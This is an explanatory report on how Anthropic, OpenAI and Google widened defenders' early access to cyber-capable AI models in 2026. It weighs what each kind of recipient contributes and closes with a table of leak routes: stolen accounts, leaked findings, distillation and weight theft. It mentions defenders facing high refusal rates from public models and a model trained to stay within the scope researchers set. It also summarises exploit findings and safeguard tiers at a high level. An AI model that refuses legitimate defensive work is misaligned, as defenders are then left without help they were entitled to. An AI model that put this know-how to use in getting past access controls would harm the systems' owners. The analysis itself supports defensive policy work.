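# Widening early defender access to frontier AI models, and the risk of leaks

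## What is privileged defender access, and how far has it spread?

Privileged defender access means that an AI developer lets people who protect computer systems use a model, or a less restricted version of a model, that is not available to the public. Developers provide this access through trusted-access programs, and the organisations and people in them are called recipients. As of December 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google each run such a program. OpenAI started the oldest of the three in February 2026. All three developed around models so good at finding software flaws that the companies hesitated to sell them to everyone.

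Banks, water utilities, hospitals and the companies that write their software all run code with undiscovered mistakes in it. If they can search that code with the best available tool some months before criminals or hostile states have an equal one, they can fix a good part of it first. This period, when defenders have an ability that attackers lack, is called the head start. Much of the argument about early-access programs concerns how many organisations should get it, because any organisation that has the tool could also let it leak.

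### One skill, two uses

A vulnerability is a mistake in a program that lets an outsider make it do something its owner didn't intend. An exploit is the input or code that uses the mistake to break in, and a patch is the correction. A zero-day is a vulnerability that the people who could fix it don't know about.

Defenders and attackers do much of the same work. Both read the code, guess which inputs the programmer didn't foresee, and run the program on them to see whether it breaks. Both then try to build an exploit. Attackers intend to use it, while defenders need it to learn whether the flaw is dangerous and later to check that the patch works.

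OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) describes how the company's researchers used GPT-5.6-Cyber, a model trained for security work, to search for flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. The model found that V8's compiler skipped a safety check when it converted values to integers, so an undefined value could become a very large number. A program that then used that number as a position in a list could read or overwrite memory outside the list. The model also found a second flaw that provided a way out of the protective enclosure around V8's memory. OpenAI's staff confirmed the findings and reported them to Google, which issued a fix. A criminal who ran the same search would have had the first stages of an attack on Chrome users.

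The wording of a request often doesn't show whether it is meant for defense or attack. OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) compares the company's models on a published flaw in React, a common toolkit for building websites. When a user asked for a working exploit, ordinary GPT-5.5 refused, while the version for verified defenders wrote one, along with a practice server to test it on. When the user then asked to run the exploit against a live address, the defenders' version also refused. Only GPT-5.5-Cyber, the most permissive of the three, built the tool for doing so. A tester hired by the site's owner and an attacker could have made the same requests, so a developer who wants to help only the tester has to consider who is asking.

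Until recently, a shortage of skilled people kept this problem small. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) gives examples of how that changed with Claude Mythos Preview, the model that prompted the company's first defender program. The model found a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, that let anyone who could connect to a machine crash it. It also found a 16-year-old flaw in the video software FFmpeg, in a line of code that automated testing tools had run five million times. In Linux, it combined several flaws in the core of the system to turn an ordinary user's access into complete control of the machine. Anthropic reports that the model made nearly all of its discoveries without human steering.

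A developer with such a model could lock it away, sell it to everyone, sell it with the security skills blocked, or give it to defenders first. Locking it away helps only if nobody else builds one. Selling it to everyone gives attackers and defenders access on the same day, which favors attackers because they need only one unrepaired flaw, while defenders have to confirm each finding, write a patch and install it on every affected machine. Blocking the security skills hurts defenders, who need them. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) describes defenders facing high refusal rates across the leading models, and Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026) acknowledges that the safeguards on its public models block most cyber work. Giving the model to defenders first avoids all three problems, as long as nobody else gets hold of it.

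### Using a model and holding it

A trained model consists of its weights, a very large set of numbers. Anyone who copies the weights can run the model on other machines without the developer's involvement, and nobody can take the copy back.

Recipients in these programs use a hosted model. They send requests to computers run by the developer or a cloud company and get answers back, but they do not receive the model's weights. Anthropic's first partners reached Mythos Preview through Anthropic's interface and through the clouds of Amazon, Google and Microsoft. Because the model stays on the host's computers, the developer can log and screen requests and close accounts. How much the developer can see varies. OpenAI warned in *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026) that it may know less about the user and their purpose when requests arrive through someone else's platform,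 and that it might restrict customers who want no record kept of their requests.

Under this arrangement, the weights have to sit in the data centres that serve the model, so each additional data centre is another place from which a thief could copy them. Adding a recipient, such as a hospital, creates more accounts that a thief could misuse but no new copy of the model.

So "a leak" can mean several things, and they are far from equally bad:

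- In an **access leak**, unauthorised people use the model through a recipient's or supplier's account. The developer can cut them off once it notices.
- In a **weight leak**, someone copies the model weights. Nothing undoes this.
- In a **findings leak**, details of flaws found with the model reach attackers before anyone has fixed them. The developer's control over the model is little help here, since the findings are ordinary text in a recipient's files. The traditional protection is an embargo, an agreement among those told of a flaw to keep it secret until a set date.

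Abilities can also leak through distillation, which means training another model on a stronger model's outputs so that it gains some of the same abilities. Distillation requires a great many outputs, but it doesn't require access to the stronger model's weights.

Under output-only access, outsiders receive finished results from a developer's model, such as a patch, but cannot prompt the model themselves. OpenAI lets security firms offer this kind of access to their customers, with the firms' trained staff operating the model. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* has a matching category for managed services, where customers never see the model's raw output.

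The difference between privileged and public access has changed during the year. In April, Glasswing's partners had a model that Anthropic did not sell in any form. Now the difference is largely in what users are permitted to do. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* describes Mythos 5.2, which vetted organisations can use, and the public Fable 5.2 as the same underlying model, with safeguards in Fable that block or limit its performance in risky areas.

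OpenAI's August figures also indicate that much of the skill is already in the general model. On a set of requests for advanced work such as bypassing a login or chaining exploits, the specialised model, GPT-5.6-Cyber, completed 95.0%. The general model, GPT-5.6 Sol, completed 1.5%, or 2.0% with the outer filters removed for approved defenders. But on a hard test of building a full exploit for V8 within 300 turns, the unfiltered general model did better than the specialised one. An outsider who gets around a public model's refusals therefore gains some of what a stolen recipient account would provide, even if no recipient has leaked anything.

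### How a head start ends

A head start can end through a leak, a rival's equal model, a general release or an official order.

However careful recipients are, they cannot prevent a rival from releasing a comparable model. In *Expanding Project Glasswing* (June 2026), Anthropic expected many other AI companies to have Mythos-class models within 6 to 12 months, and thought they might release them without safeguards against misuse. A leak therefore shortens defenders' head start only by the time left before a rival's release.

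The developer decides whether and when to release a model generally, and general release can come quickly. *Google Touts Powerful Cybersecurity Capabilities in Gemini 4 Carbon Model* (Kovacs, 2026) reported on 29 October that Google was giving its new model to vetted defenders first. *Google Widens Gemini 4 Carbon Access After AI Agents Verify Signal Code* (Kovacs, 2026) reported on 10 November that paying developers and businesses could have it too. The twelve days between these reports are short compared with the time many organisations need to test and install a single patch. After the wider release, any advantage the first users kept would have to come from lighter restrictions.

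An official order differs from the other three because it takes the tool away from defenders without giving attackers anything. This has happened once, in June, when a US export-control directive suspended all access to Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Anthropic later restored Mythos 5 to a set of US organisations with the government's approval.

### Anthropic starts with a list

Anthropic first gave selected institutions access to Mythos Preview through Project Glasswing, which opened on 7 April with eleven named outside partners, including Amazon Web Services, Apple, Cisco, CrowdStrike, Google, JPMorganChase, the Linux Foundation and Microsoft. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also got access. Anthropic favoured code that runs nearly everywhere, so that one repair would protect many customers. It promised up to $100 million in usage credits. The company ruled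 out a general release of Mythos Preview, but hoped to build safeguards that would allow wide use of later models of the same class.

The 2 June expansion added about 150 organisations, including some in industries that the first group had mostly missed, such as power, water and healthcare. Anthropic estimated that, for most of the new partners, a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. It also wrote in the announcement that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers would probably need the most advanced tools. Glasswing had quadrupled in size but still reached roughly one in a thousand of them.

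After that, Anthropic widened access mainly by varying what people received. The Mythos 5 generation came in two forms, one of which, Fable, was for the public. ThaiCERT's *Anthropic Expands Access to Mythos 5 AI Model to Strengthen Cyber Defense* (2026) reports that in August the company began delivering Mythos 5's security skills through partners' products and through Claude Security, its service for scanning code and suggesting patches. Customers of these services can benefit from the model without joining the list.

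The October reform replaced a single level of verified access with three tiers. Defense Access is for everyday protective work and is open to individual researchers and volunteer maintainers as well as companies. Red Team Access is for people whose job is to break into systems with the owner's permission. Specialized Access covers high-risk tests of systems such as power grids and interbank transfers, and existing Glasswing members move into it. Each tier has stricter conditions than the one before. Anthropic sets no default limit on the number of users for Defense Access, but allows each organisation 75 users for Red Team Access and 25 for Specialized Access.

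In *Introducing the Anthropic Cyber Mission*, published two days later, Anthropic (2026) admitted that Glasswing had not yet reduced cyber risk enough. It added a program for operators of critical infrastructure and free scans for open-source projects, whose code anyone may use and whose maintainers are often short of resources. Most recently, Anthropic gave verified government security teams access to Mythos 5.2 through AWS GovCloud, Amazon's separate cloud for US public bodies (*Verified U.S. public sector cyber defenders can now find and fix*, 2026).

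Lower prices have also widened access. Mythos Preview cost $25 per million tokens (fragments of text) it read and $125 per million it wrote. Mythos 5.2 starts at $8 and $40, about two-thirds less.

### OpenAI starts with identity checks

OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber began as a pilot in February, with automated identity checks for individuals and more permissive models for a limited set of organisations. On 14 April, a week after Glasswing's launch, OpenAI announced that it was expanding the programme to thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) wrote on his blog that individual applicants submit a photo of a government-issued ID, which a company called Persona processes.

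OpenAI presented this as a matter of principle, saying it did not think it "practical or appropriate to centrally decide who gets to defend themselves" and preferred objective criteria that software could increasingly apply. OpenAI researcher Fouad Matin told reporters that nobody should be "picking winners and losers" in cybersecurity, according to Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users*. The article compared the plan with Anthropic's rollout to about 40 organisations.

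Two days later, OpenAI's *Accelerating the cyber defense ecosystem that protects us all* (2026) nonetheless named 17 participants, mostly large banks and security companies. Five of them (Cisco, CrowdStrike, JPMorgan Chase, NVIDIA and Palo Alto Networks) were also among Glasswing's launch partners. Because of such overlaps, adding up the programs' memberships overstates how many organisations have access. A break-in at one of these five firms could also expose two developers' models at once.

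From May onward OpenAI relied on security vendors. As Axios' *OpenAI rolls out more capable version of cyber model* explains, approved organisations had mostly used the cyber models on systems they owned or had permission to test. The June partner program let vendors build GPT-5.5 with eased restrictions into the products and services they sell. OpenAI's *Putting frontier cyber models in more trusted hands* (2026) extended that program in August, and Axios listed Accenture and IBM among the companies that could now work with customers this way. By admitting one company, OpenAI can thus reach thousands of organisations that would never apply themselves.

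By then the program was called Daybreak and had two tiers. Daybreak Blue gives approved defenders the general models without the outer filters, and Daybreak Red adds the specialised cyber models. In September OpenAI's *Daybreak for Frontline Defenders* (2026) reported thousands of members across 2,000 approved organisations and workspaces. In the same announcement, OpenAI committed $1 billion to subsidised access, training and support, starting in the United States with defenders that have little money, such as water systems, local governments and community banks. Help Net Security's *OpenAI is putting $1 billion behind Daybreak for defenders* notes that the $1 billion is credit for OpenAI's own products, which the company wants recipients to use up within six months. This still widens access considerably, but a utility with no one to act on the results may struggle to use the credit well.

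### Google arrives later and moves faster

Google's comparable program, Fairwind, is for governments and trusted partners. Flynn (2026) announced it on 2 September in *Proactive cyber defense for governments and enterprises*. In July, *Introducing Gemini 3.5 Flash Cyber* (Popa and Flynn, 2026) had presented the company's model for finding and patching flaws. Google DeepMind's *Fairwind Program* names governments, healthcare providers and telecommunications services as priorities and explicitly promises them a head start. Partners may give access only to their own security teams and may not share or resell it. Fairwind is therefore stricter than Daybreak about passing the model's benefits on to customers.

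In October Google took the same approach with its main models. Zorz (2026), in *Google says Gemini 4 Argon can find and patch critical software flaws*, reported that trusted defenders would get Gemini 4 Argon first, without its cyber guardrails, and that developers, businesses and consumers would get it later. Carbon came four weeks later. The size of the program is uncertain. ThreatCluster's *Google Launches Fairwind Program with Advanced Cyber AI Models* (2026), an automated news summary, puts the number of partners at more than 650, but it is unclear whether all of them can use the models.

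| Date (2026) | Developer | What opened, and to whom | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| February | OpenAI | Trusted Access for Cyber pilot: identity checks for individuals, more permissive models for a few organisations | OpenAI |
| 7 April | Anthropic | Project Glasswing: Mythos Preview for about 50 organisations | Anthropic |
| 14 April | OpenAI | Expansion to thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams; GPT-5.4-Cyber for the top tiers | OpenAI |
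| 7 May | OpenAI | GPT-5.5-Cyber in limited preview for defenders of critical infrastructure | OpenAI |
| 2 June | Anthropic | About 150 more organisations, in more than 15 countries | Anthropic |
| 9 June | Anthropic | Mythos 5 for vetted partners; Fable 5, with safeguards, for the public | Anthropic |
| 22 June | OpenAI | Security vendors may use GPT-5.5 with eased restrictions in customer products | Axios |
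| 10 August | OpenAI | Daybreak Blue and Red tiers; GPT-5.6-Cyber | OpenAI |
| 21 August | Anthropic | Mythos 5 through partners' products and, for enterprise customers, Claude Security scans | ThaiCERT |
| 2 September | Google | Fairwind, for governments and trusted partners | Flynn |
| 3 September | OpenAI | $1 billion in subsidised Daybreak access and support | OpenAI |
| 6 October | Anthropic | Three access tiers, the lowest open to individuals | Anthropic |
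| 29 October | Google | Gemini 4 Carbon for vetted defenders | Kovacs |
| 10 November | Google | Gemini 4 Carbon for paying developers and businesses | Kovacs |
| 30 November | Anthropic | Mythos 5.2 for verified US public-sector teams in AWS GovCloud | Anthropic |

One company's announcement often follows another's within days or weeks. Willison took GPT-5.4-Cyber to be OpenAI's response to Mythos. The dates don't prove that competition determined how quickly companies widened access, but they make it hard to believe that each company relied only on its own estimate of the risk.

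### How different were the two approaches?

In April, Anthropic and OpenAI had different philosophies about who should get early access. Anthropic approached a short list of institutions whose failure would hurt the most people, while OpenAI opened applications to the many defenders who could prove they were legitimate through identity checks. A short list suits the makers of operating systems but misses the lone maintainer of a small, widely used component. Identity checks can find that maintainer, but they confirm who someone is and reveal little about what that person intends.

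The gap was narrower in practice than the headline numbers suggested, because those numbers covered different kinds of access. The thousands of defenders in OpenAI's count got existing models with fewer refusals. GPT-5.4-Cyber, the permissive model, went at first to a limited group of vetted vendors, organisations and researchers. Alongside Glasswing, Anthropic ran a separate verification program that eased the safeguards on its ordinary models for vetted security professionals. Both companies therefore reserved their stronger offering for a small group and made the weaker one more widely available. The newsletter AppSec Santa (2026) lists a TechCrunch headline from 30 April teasing OpenAI for restricting its cyber model after criticising Anthropic's limits on Mythos.

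Anthropic and OpenAI have since each adopted much of the other's method. Individuals can now apply to Anthropic with a government ID and a live selfie, and the company aims to answer applications for the lowest tier within two days. That tier includes Mythos models, which only about 50 organisations could use in April. OpenAI has become more restrictive with its strongest systems. eSecurity Planet's *OpenAI Launches GPT-5.6-Cyber for Advanced Defensive Security Testing* relays an Axios report that the company delayed its Astra model in August after safety tests put the model's hacking ability at the level OpenAI calls Critical. *OpenAI debuts new cybersecurity-focused AI model amid growing alarm* (Shao, 2026) reports that in November the company offered GPT-6 Cyber to only a small number of approved customers at first. According to OpenAI's *GPT‑6 Cyber*, the model is trained to stay within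 the scope that researchers set, which is a precaution against the model's own conduct as well as the user's.

Anthropic and OpenAI still differ in emphasis. Anthropic caps the number of users in its upper tiers and reviews applicants for the highest tier jointly with the US government. OpenAI spends heavily to recruit defenders who would not otherwise take part. Both companies now give many defenders limited access and a few defenders fuller access, so the practical dispute has shifted from whether to admit many recipients to how much each one should be able to do.

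An organisation without early access will face attackers' new AI tools without having had such tools itself. HaystackID, a data-services firm, wrote that defenders outside Glasswing "inherit the threat model without the tool." An organisation with access can repair its systems early, which protects everyone who depends on them, but it also brings employees, contractors, passwords and files describing unpatched flaws. Its leak rate, the chance per month that it causes a leak, may be very low, but the combined chance across a few hundred organisations can still be considerable. Adding a recipient mostly benefits that recipient and the people it serves, while a bad enough leak shortens the head start for every other defender, including those who guarded their access well.

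## What does each added group of defenders contribute?

A new recipient's contribution depends on how much of the repair it can do itself. A company that makes a browser can find a flaw in it, write a fix and send it to every user. A hospital that finds the same flaw can only report it to the company and wait for a fix. Software makers, infrastructure operators, security vendors and governments therefore contribute different things, even when they have the same model.

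### One flaw, from discovery to installation

The free cryptography library wolfSSL runs on billions of devices. When Anthropic scanned it with Mythos Preview, the model found a flaw and built an exploit that let an attacker forge the certificates websites use to prove their identity. A criminal could have used the exploit to run a fake bank site that looked entirely genuine.

Discovering a flaw is the first of several steps. In Anthropic's process for open-source code, people then check each finding, usually at one of six outside security firms. They reproduce the flaw, judge how serious it is and check that no fix already exists. Disclosure, a private report to the software's maintainers, comes next. The maintainers write, test and release a patch, as wolfSSL's have done. Installation comes last and can take longest. A company that builds wolfSSL into a router has to add the corrected version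 to its own software, and then the router's owner has to install the update. Anthropic (2026) warns on its public dashboard of open-source findings that a released patch may not be widely installed.

Each kind of recipient speeds up a different part of this sequence:

| Recipient | What it can do with the model | Steps it shortens most | What usually holds it up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Makers of widely used software | Find, check and correct flaws in their own code | Discovery to patch | Customers who install updates late |
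| Infrastructure operators | Find unsafe settings and exposed machines; correct code they wrote themselves | Installation | Suppliers' code they can't change, and equipment they can't easily switch off |
| Security vendors | Sort alerts, check flaws and suggest repairs for many customers | Checking and installation | Customers without a contract, or without staff to act |
| Governments | Repair their own systems; train and fund smaller public bodies | Installation | Budgets and hiring |

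### Makers of widely used software

A software maker that searches its own code barely needs a separate disclosure step, because the people who find a flaw work with the people who can fix it. Mozilla, the clearest example, found and fixed 271 vulnerabilities in Firefox 150 while testing Mythos Preview. According to Anthropic, that was more than ten times as many as Mozilla had found in Firefox 148 with Claude Opus 4.6, an earlier model. Anthropic's *Defense at the pace threats now demand* puts the total at more than 20 times Mozilla's monthly average.

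Mozilla's figure of 271 counts flaws that were fixed, which makes it more informative than most numbers in this field. But it doesn't come from a controlled comparison, and Mozilla may have searched harder with a new tool than it does in an ordinary month. The figure also doesn't show how many of the flaws an attacker could have used.

The larger and better-known figure is the number of flaws found. About a month after Glasswing opened, Anthropic reported that its roughly 50 partners had found more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity flaws. Most partners had found hundreds each. Cloudflare, whose network carries traffic for many websites, found 2,000 bugs in its most important systems and rated 400 of them high or critical. Its team thought the model raised fewer false alarms than human testers do. Several partners told Anthropic they were finding bugs more than ten times as fast as before.

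Anthropic collected these numbers from its partners and has not published the list behind them because, it says, details would endanger users until patches are widely installed. That reason is sensible, but it leaves outsiders to take the total on trust. The security expert Bruce Schneier (2026), in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, called this a big problem and found it odd that almost none of the reported flaws had been patched.

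Anthropic's separate scan of open-source code gives a rough idea of how much to discount the partners' total. Reviewers, nearly all from the outside firms, examined 1,752 findings that the model had rated high or critical. They confirmed that 90.6% were real flaws, but only 62.4% were both real and high or critical. At the same error rate, the partners' total would fall to about 6,200 serious flaws, which is still a lot for one month. Their error rate may differ, though, because they know their own code and may have checked their findings before reporting them.

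Anthropic has not published how many of the 10,000 flaws the partners repaired, but there are indirect signs that repairs sped up. One Palo Alto Networks release contained more than five times the usual number of patches, and Oracle was finding and fixing flaws several times faster than before.

The June expansion added many more companies and nonprofits whose code other organisations rely on. For most of these new partners, Anthropic estimates that a major attack could affect over 100 million people. This is a reasonable basis for choosing whom to admit first, but it measures the damage from an attack, not how much the model lowers the chance of one. The estimates also cannot be added together. If attacks on just over half of the 150 new partners would each affect 100 million people, the sum is already close to the world's population, which means many people must depend on several partners.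 Fixing one partner's code leaves those people exposed through the others.

### Operators, vendors and governments

Power companies and water utilities run a lot of software they didn't write. With a strong model, they can look for default passwords, machines that shouldn't be reachable from the internet, and old versions of libraries like wolfSSL. They can also fix their own scripts and programs. But if the model finds a flaw in a valve controller, a water utility usually has to wait for the manufacturer to release a fix, then install it without interrupting the water supply.

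Even software makers can't always meet short deadlines for such equipment. Anthropic's *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026) shortens the wait between reporting a serious flaw and publishing it from 90 days to 30, starting with reports made in January 2027. It makes an exception for software that is hard to deploy, such as that in critical infrastructure, for which Anthropic will agree a timetable with the supplier.

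Operators can also use the model to catch attacks in progress. Anthropic reports that Mythos Preview helped a Glasswing bank stop a fraudulent $1.5 million transfer after someone had broken into a customer's email account and made fake phone calls. No patch would have prevented that fraud, so counts of software flaws leave out part of what operators gain. A single case can't show how often the model does better than a bank's existing fraud checks.

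Security vendors already monitor many operators' systems. Anthropic argues in *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) that building the model into tools that hospitals and utilities already run is the fastest way to reach them. Hospital and utility staff then don't have to learn how to use the model. A vendor's engineers can also use what they learn at one utility at the next.

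Anthropic's Critical Infrastructure Defense Program, launched in October as part of its Cyber Mission, relies on this. Sabin (2026) reports in *Anthropic's plan to protect critical infrastructure* that the company will give its models, on-site engineers and research on attackers to firms that already protect infrastructure, and those firms will find and fix flaws in their customers' systems. The founding partners include the industrial-security specialists Dragos and Nozomi Networks, as well as Rockwell Automation and Hitachi, which make industrial equipment and can therefore repair code that a utility could not repair itself.

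That suits the problem better than giving every utility an account, but it still leaves gaps. Anthropic did not specify whether the partners get the models free or who pays for the computing. Sabin adds that it is unclear how the firms will test and install repairs without disrupting the utilities' operations. A small utility that can't afford a security contractor gains nothing from the contractor's access unless someone else pays for the work.

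Governments run elections, benefit payments and emergency services, so they are operators too. StateScoop's *Anthropic launches $15M cyber defense program* reports that, according to Anthropic, one state's security team found more than 40 flaws in its systems within hours. The program offers state, local, tribal and territorial governments weekly training and up to $15 million in credits, but only for models that the public can already use. If that state's team also used public models, its result supports helping governments use them but only weakly supports giving governments privileged access.

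A government can also pass help on to smaller bodies. Axios' *OpenAI launches plan to protect critical infrastructure from AI cyberattacks* reports that OpenAI is starting a pilot with the Multi-State Information Sharing and Analysis Center, which serves state and local governments, to train those governments' defenders to use OpenAI's models. StateScoop notes that the center and a federal cybersecurity grant program for states have lost federal support. AI credits don't replace that money, because a town can't use them to hire staff.

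### Counting the fixes

The most detailed public record of repairs covers open-source software that Anthropic scanned itself. By 2 November, Anthropic had counted 37,966 candidate flaws. Outside firms had reviewed 6,376 of them and confirmed 6,009 as real. Anthropic and the firms had reported 5,087 findings to 680 projects, and the projects had patched 629 of those findings.

VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) gives a much lower number. VulnCheck, which sells vulnerability data, found only 217 entries marked fixed in Anthropic's public ledger, which has an entry for each finding. Poireault's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026) adds that another 4,866 had gone to maintainers but were not marked fixed, and that 193 were still waiting for a report.

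Both numbers come from Anthropic. *Glasswing* (2026), by the German trade site KIberblick, explains that the 217 are part of the 629. The larger figure includes every reported flaw for which maintainers have since released a fix, whether or not they answered the report. It is probably closer to the true number of repairs, but outsiders can more easily check the ledger entries one by one.

The choice between the ledger and the dashboard matters most for the trend. VulnCheck found that the ledger gained only 15 fixes between early September and early November, and called the numbers damning. But *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (Garrity, 2026) recorded 421 patched flaws on Anthropic's dashboard in September. That count rose by 208 to 629 over about the same two months, so repairs have continued, though slowly.

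Maintainers have also patched a growing share of the reported flaws, from 6% (97 of 1,596) on 22 May to 12% by November. The May figures come from a copy of the dashboard's data in a post on a mailing list run by the security project Openwall (2026). False reports probably lower the share. Anthropic had sent 3,225 of the 5,087 reports to maintainers without an outside check, often because a project asked for everything the model had found.

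The quality of these reports varies. Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the widely used data-transfer tool curl, received 45 of them. According to VulnCheck, curl had rejected 19 of the 34 published so far, confirmed six as minor and not yet assessed nine. This is consistent with Anthropic's figure that 94.2% of reviewed findings are real, because that figure covers only findings that the outside firms examined and includes flaws that maintainers already knew about or don't plan to fix. Among the flaws for which Garrity could compare severity ratings, Claude rated 91.5% high or critical, while the maintainers agreed on only 51.3%.

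VulnCheck also argues that the danger was exaggerated, since attackers have used only two of the 442 published flaws it credits to Anthropic. But the number would also be low if defenders were fixing flaws before attackers found them, so it doesn't show whether the danger was exaggerated.

### Do more recipients help if repair is slow?

One objection to admitting more organisations is that the world already has more known flaws than it can fix. Anthropic's statements support much of this. In May it said that progress now depended on how fast people could verify, disclose and patch flaws. In October it said that finding vulnerabilities was easier than ever, and admitted that cyber risk had not fallen enough. Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) reports more than 29,000 candidate flaws, of which people had been able to review about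 6,000.

The objection would be decisive if every recipient only found flaws for others to fix. Some maintainers asked Anthropic to slow down as early as May because they needed more time to design patches. Another hundred organisations searching the same open-source projects would mostly add to the backlog of unpatched flaws.

They would also find many of the same flaws. Garrity counted 18 flaws that someone had patched before Anthropic reported them. Anthropic's ledger also lists duplicates, which *About this dashboard* (2026) defines as bugs that match another of the company's own findings. These entries rose from two to about 1,670 in two months. VulnCheck took the rise as further evidence that others were finding the flaws first, but it shows how often Claude models found the same bug twice and is little evidence about outsiders. Anthropic does say that rediscovery is becoming more common,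 and it gave this as a reason for shortening its deadlines. A flaw waiting in a queue is therefore less likely to remain secret than it was a year ago.

But many recipients have their own engineers, so when Mozilla searches Firefox, volunteers elsewhere don't have to do the repairs. KIberblick points out that the ledger also leaves out what Glasswing partners such as Microsoft or Cisco quietly fix in their own products. VulnCheck's count is therefore good evidence about Anthropic's open-source reports but poor evidence about what another software maker would contribute.

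Companies were already patching far more vulnerabilities than volunteers in May. In the three weeks after Anthropic released Claude Security, business customers used a public model to patch more than 2,100 vulnerabilities. By then, open-source maintainers had patched 97 of those Anthropic had reported. Anthropic attributes much of the difference to businesses fixing their own code, while open-source repairs usually depend on volunteers and a formal disclosure process. The two counts may include flaws of very different severity, so the ratio between them means little. But the explanation is convincing, and it suggests that developers should ask applicants how many flaws they can repair in a month as well as how many systems they want to scan.

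The model can do some of the repair work too. By June, many Glasswing partners were using Mythos Preview to write patches and to check new code before release, according to Anthropic. Checking code before release is especially useful because mistakes caught then never reach customers, so nobody has to disclose a flaw or install a patch. But these checks don't help with old equipment that is already installed, such as in a pumping station.

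Repair is therefore a strong reason to be selective about admitting organisations, but not to stop admitting them. Another company with its own widely used code and enough programmers to fix it still adds a lot, especially if outsiders can't see that code. Another organisation that wants to search popular open-source projects adds much less, unless it also sends patches that maintainers can accept.

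### Small utilities, hospitals and volunteers

The case for much wider access rests on the people a selective program leaves out. Axios notes that infrastructure operators have long lacked the budget, staff and time to improve their defenses. A joint report by three security organizations, the Cloud Security Alliance, the SANS Institute and OWASP, concluded that attackers using AI would probably overwhelm organizations in the near term, according to CyberScoop's *Anthropic expanding access to Project Glasswing*. Organizations with the fewest staff are the least able to cope with such attacks.

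Faster patching elsewhere can temporarily increase the risk to organizations that are slow to install updates. An attacker can compare a patched program with the old version to find the flaw, then look for machines still running the old one. Anthropic will also begin publishing full technical details 30 days after a patch is available, instead of 45. A large bank may manage to install hundreds of extra updates in time, but a rural hospital with one technician may not, so the early access that protects the bank could increase the hospital's risk until it catches up.

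These are good reasons to think small operators are among the most exposed, but the evidence is weaker than people often suggest. The available reports describe shortages of money and staff. They don't compare how often small and large operators suffer serious attacks, or how many people each attack harms. A successful attack on a major software supplier could also reach thousands of small operators at once, which is a reason to admit the supplier first even if the main goal is to protect small operators.

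An exposed organisation would not necessarily benefit from direct access. A utility without a security team would get a list of flaws, many of them in products it can't change. Anthropic predicts that hundreds of thousands of defenders will need the most advanced tools, but that prediction doesn't specify how they should get them. The company also acknowledges that infrastructure is "hard to defend in many ways that AI cannot fix" (quoted in Johnson, 2026, *Anthropic rolls out program for 'long-term commitment' to secure critical infrastructure*).

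For most small utilities and hospitals, an engineer who can inventory equipment, test updates and plan downtime would probably do more good than an account on the strongest model. The same is probably true of the basic measures Anthropic recommends to all network defenders: safer default settings, a second login step and good records of activity. These measures reduce the harm from undiscovered flaws and don't depend on any particular patch arriving in time. The engineer can use the model, or ask a security vendor to use it, without the utility having its own access. This also reduces the risk of leaks, because the utility has no account to steal, though its vendor still does.

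Much of the promised help comes as credit for using AI. Anthropic's Defender Advantage Fund offers $35 million in credits for open-source security, while the company donated $4 million directly to open-source security organisations through Glasswing. Credits can pay for automated scans and draft patches. But as TNW's *Anthropic will give defenders what its strongest model finds* (2026) puts it, "Credits are not maintainers", and they help projects that already have people to run the model. OpenAI's $1 billion commitment also covers training and support, so it is more useful to small operators than credits alone. But Axios notes that many of these operators also need more workers who understand the physical systems they protect.

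Volunteer maintainers can change their own code, and they often know better than anyone whether a finding matters. A maintainer who wants to use the strongest model to test a difficult patch has a good claim to access, but one who already has too many reports needs fewer and better ones. In October, Anthropic launched OSS Scanner, a free service that sends projects that sign up an explanation of each flaw, a demonstration and a suggested patch. No human reviews the reports first, so maintainers get them sooner but have to do more of the checking themselves.

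A high volume of reports can also weaken security. KIberblick reports that since 26 October, curl has accepted reports of low- and medium-severity flaws only in public, because of the volume arriving from all sources. Attackers can now read about those flaws as soon as the maintainers do.

Checking reports before sending them seems to help. KIberblick runs an AI-assisted search for flaws, and it checks each finding a second time and adds reproducible evidence before a maintainer sees it. It says it has reported 120 findings to 15 projects, which have fixed 80% of them. KIberblick has an interest in presenting its service well, and 15 projects are far easier to look after than 680. Still, the result suggests that paying people to check findings and prepare patches would help maintainers more than another round of scanning.

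Anthropic plans to start its infrastructure program with a small group of providers to learn which methods are practical. If it publishes how long its engineers take to get a repair running in a working water plant, and what that costs, developers will be much better able to decide what to offer the next thousand utilities.

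## By what routes does access escape from a recipient?

When a utility joins a trusted-access program, or has a security vendor use a model on its behalf, the utility or the vendor holds several things worth stealing: a login to the model, files describing flaws that nobody has fixed yet, and the model's accumulated answers, which another company could train on. But the utility never receives the model weights, so a thief who copied everything on its servers would still not have the model.

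Another recipient therefore adds a lot to some risks and almost nothing to others:

| What escapes | Who could cause it | Would the developer notice? | What can the developer reverse? | Does another recipient add risk? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Use of the model (access leak) | An employee who shares a login, a thief with stolen passwords, a careless supplier, a state with people inside a recipient | Often, if the use is heavy or strange; less often if it is light | Future use, but not answers the intruder has saved | Yes, for each person who can log in |
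| Details of unfixed flaws (findings leak) | Anyone who can read the files, including suppliers and intruders | Rarely, because copying a file leaves no trace in the model's logs | Nothing, though a patch makes the details useless wherever people install it | Yes, especially if the recipient searches many other organisations' systems |
| Outputs good enough for distillation | A rival developer or a state, using its own, borrowed or stolen accounts | Sometimes, because it takes a great many outputs | Future outputs, but not what the other model has learned | Somewhat, through answers that public models refuse to give |
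| Model weights (weight leak) | An insider or intruder at the developer or a hosting company | Perhaps, but possibly too late | Nothing | No, unless the recipient needs a new hosting site |

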